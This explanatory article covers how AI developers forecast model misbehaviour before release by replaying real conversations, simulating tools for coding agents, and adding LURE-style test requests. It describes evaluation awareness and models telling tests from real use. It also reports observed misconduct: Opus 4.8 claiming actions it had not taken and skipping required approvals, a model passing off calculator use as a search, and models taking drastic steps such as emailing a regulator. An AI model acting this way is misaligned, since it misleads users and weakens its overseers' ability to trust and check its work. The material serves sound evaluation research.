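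Making the tests more realistic also moved them away from their original purpose, especially with GPT-5.5. Its criticisms reflected the test's purpose only about 9% of the time, compared with 49% for Opus 4.8. A more natural conversation is of little use to the shop if the agent never reaches the refund the test was meant to examine.

The more realistic tests produced different kinds of misconduct. Sonnet 4.6 more often went along with harm hidden in routine work. Opus 4.8 more often reported actions it had not taken and skipped required approvals during long tasks. GPT-5.5 took fewer drastic steps, such as emailing a regulator, because the tests no longer included the blunt orders and obvious wrongdoing that had prompted them. Evaluation awareness cannot explain all of these differences, because the situations had changed too.

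For the same amount of computation, a team could instead run longer tests. When Ahlqvist and colleagues allowed 235 turns instead of 30, they found more worrying behaviour, but the tests were less realistic. They consider longer tests better for finding as much misconduct as possible in current models, which rarely appear to behave well just because they are being tested. Realism matters more if a team suspects that its agent does behave well for that reason.

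### OpenAI's deployment simulation

Instead of making an invented conversation look real, OpenAI starts from a real one. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how the company uses conversations with an existing model to forecast how a new one will behave:

1. The researchers draw a random sample of recent conversations and automatically remove account details and identifying information.
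2. They choose a message from the user, keep the conversation up to that point and delete everything after it.
3. The new model writes the next reply.
4. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
5. Another model checks each reply for known kinds of misbehaviour, and the share of replies with each kind becomes the forecast.
6. If OpenAI releases the new model, the researchers make the same measurements on its real conversations and compare them with the forecast.

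Suppose a user has spent ten messages planning a household budget with the old model, then asks for the yearly total. The new model receives the whole conversation, including the old model's replies, and answers that last question. It might use its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search, which OpenAI calls "calculator hacking".

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 and covered four releases in the GPT-5 series. It tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including hateful content and lying about tool use. The forecasts for GPT-5.4 were the strictest test because the researchers fixed them before looking at the results. But they had improved the method after the model's release, so these were not purely advance predictions. The forecasts for earlier models were retrospective.

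### How accurate the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues tested whether their simulation could predict if a kind of misbehaviour would become more or less common. For rates that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it predicted the right direction 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's existing tests, which use difficult prompts that made earlier models misbehave.

Those percentages come from only 13 cases, of which the simulation predicted 12 correctly and the existing tests 7. Three of the existing tests' six misses concerned extremist content, where they had recorded no failures for any model and so predicted no change. Without those three cases, the simulation was right in 9 out of 10 and the existing tests in 7. Much of the simulation's advantage therefore came from this one category, but the advantage is still practical, since real conversations did contain those failures.

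To judge the forecast rates themselves, Williams and colleagues used the larger of two ratios:

error = max(predicted / actual, actual / predicted)

If the actual rate is 10 per 100,000 replies, forecasts of 15 and 6.67 both have an error of 1.5. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), this was also the median error across the study. Individual categories varied. These are some of the rates for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies:

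| Misbehaviour | Previous release | Forecast | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 24.9 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.8 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |

In the last two rows, the previous release's rate predicted the new rate better than the simulation did. The simulation did better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was no better than assuming that nothing would change. It did better in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. A company can't use this pattern to choose between the two methods in advance, because it learns which rates have changed only after the release.

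The largest forecasting error was for calculator hacking in GPT-5.4. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The automated audit would still have found this behaviour before the release of GPT-5.1, the model in which it first appeared. A method can therefore detect a new problem even if it estimates the frequency badly.

To find the source of the errors, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. The model and the users' messages were the same as in real use, so the remaining difference had to come from how the researchers generated the replies. This difference caused most of the largest errors, and without it the worst error would have been about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main fault was running the model through different software from the live product, and they have since corrected this.

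### Do models notice a replay?

Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations as tests or real use. It labelled 98.9–100% of the traditional evaluations as tests, but only 5.38% of the real conversations. OpenAI reports 5.1% for replayed conversations. Many of the clues were simple, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file named solution.py. The real conversations it mistook for tests mostly involved schoolwork or people trying out the model.

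The researchers also looked for cases where the model reasoned about how its work would be checked or graded. They found this in 0.12% of real conversations and in 0.84% to 76.0% of traditional evaluations, depending on the type. The rate in replayed conversations was again much closer to the rate in real ones.

In this experiment, GPT-5.2 replayed its own conversations. A new model would have to continue from replies that an older model wrote, and it might notice the difference in style. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues found that regenerating up to the last nine messages of a conversation did not remove the original model's influence on how test-like the conversation looked. They recommend using conversations from the same family of models where possible.

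### Simulated tools for coding agents

Replaying a coding agent's work is harder because its next step often depends on files, websites and services that have changed since. Giving an unreleased model access to the live systems could cause the damage that the test is supposed to predict. OpenAI therefore uses another language model to supply the results of the agent's tool calls. It gives this tool simulator four aids:

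| Aid | Use |
|---|---|
| The original session | Repeating a recorded result when the new agent makes the same request, including failures such as a lost connection |
| The program files as they were at the time | Running commands that need no outside service |
| Past tool requests and their results | Imitating what a tool usually returns |
| Read-only access to network services | Finding out what a request would probably have returned |

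Williams and colleagues tested the simulator on about 120,000 coding tasks by OpenAI's own staff. A judge saw a session's real ending and a simulated one, and had to pick the real one. The judge chose the simulated ending 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of the four aids, and 49.5% of the time when it had all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

The judge and the simulator both used GPT-5.4, and the researchers had improved the instructions for each over eight rounds. A different model might be better at spotting the simulation. A simulated result can also be convincing but wrong. If the shop's agent looked up an order that the original agent had never opened, the simulator might invent a believable total that hid the double charge. The original session becomes less useful as the new agent's work differs more from it.

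Comparing an agent's behaviour in the simulation with its real behaviour is a better check. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own coding sessions, its rates of misbehaviour were, in OpenAI's words, "just about, within error bars" of the real ones.

By September 2026 OpenAI was using such replays to help assess new releases. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* contrasts this modest improvement with a drop in misbehaviour from 55.4% to zero on an artificial hacking test.

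Evaluation awareness could explain part of that contrast, but the two tests also measured different behaviour. Transformer quotes Apollo's warning that low rates of misbehaviour in its own tests "do not provide substantial evidence" about Astra's alignment in either direction, because the model showed more evaluation awareness.

### Private conversations and changing use

Replays use real conversations, which may contain private information. In the ChatGPT study, OpenAI used only conversations from people who allowed it to use their data to improve its models. Even after names and account details are removed, the remaining text can sometimes identify a person, and heavier masking could change the task.

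The ChatGPT study left out business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attached files and traffic from other companies' software. The error rates for its forecasts may not apply to a company that uses the model in one of those ways.

Researchers outside OpenAI can't use its private conversations, so Williams and colleagues also tried WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. With 100,000 WildChat conversations, the average error was 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. The public conversations correctly predicted which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They are a usable substitute for private data when roughly comparing chat models, but nobody has shown that they work for agents with tools.

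Old conversations become a poorer guide when people start using a model differently. If the shop starts letting its agent issue refunds, last month's conversations will contain no refunds to replay. Williams and colleagues found that misbehaviour rates often varied more while a single model was in use than between one model and the next, although changes to the models' instructions may explain some of this. They suggest using the most recent conversations available.

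A replay of a single reply also leaves out how the user would have responded to the new model. In early experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve OpenAI's forecasts, but coding sessions may depend more on back-and-forth with the user. *SWE-Together* (2026) turns real coding sessions into 109 repeatable tasks with several user messages. Many recorded sessions are unsuitable for this because they lack a clear goal, recoverable files or a checkable result.

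*SWE-WhatIf* (2026) adds a simulated user whose requests and objections come from the recorded session. This user asks only for what the real person asked for, even if the new agent's work would have led that person to ask for something else. It also reads all the tool results, while a real person may only skim them.

### Rare failures and LURE

OpenAI does not expect its method to measure misbehaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. If a disastrous failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of one million has only about a 9.5% chance of containing one, and the audit would still have to detect it. Some kinds of deception are visible only in the model's reasoning, so the audit could miss them if models stop writing their reasoning clearly. OpenAI still uses tests designed to provoke rare and serious failures.

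*LURE* (Ivanov and Africa, 2026) replays a realistic agent session and then adds a test request at the end, such as one that gives the agent an opportunity to sabotage safety research. The paper reports that these tests are much harder for models to distinguish from real use than common benchmarks are, and that the most realistic ones come close to real conversations.

OpenAI's method keeps the user's own request, so it can estimate how often a failure will occur in production. LURE adds its own request, so it can examine a situation that might never appear in a random sample, but its failure rate does not predict the rate in production. The added request can also suggest to an agent that it is being tested if agents seldom receive anything like it.

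The shop could use both methods before switching to a new model. It would take recent support sessions, restore a branch of the database to the moment each one began and let the new agent finish the work with the copied payment service. With 2,000 sessions, it would have about a 95% chance of seeing a fault at least once if that fault occurs in one session in 670. For rarer faults, such as a double refund after a lost reply, it could add the fault to the end of an ordinary session. After the switch, the team should measure the common faults again in real sessions, because it can't find out how accurate the replay was before then.
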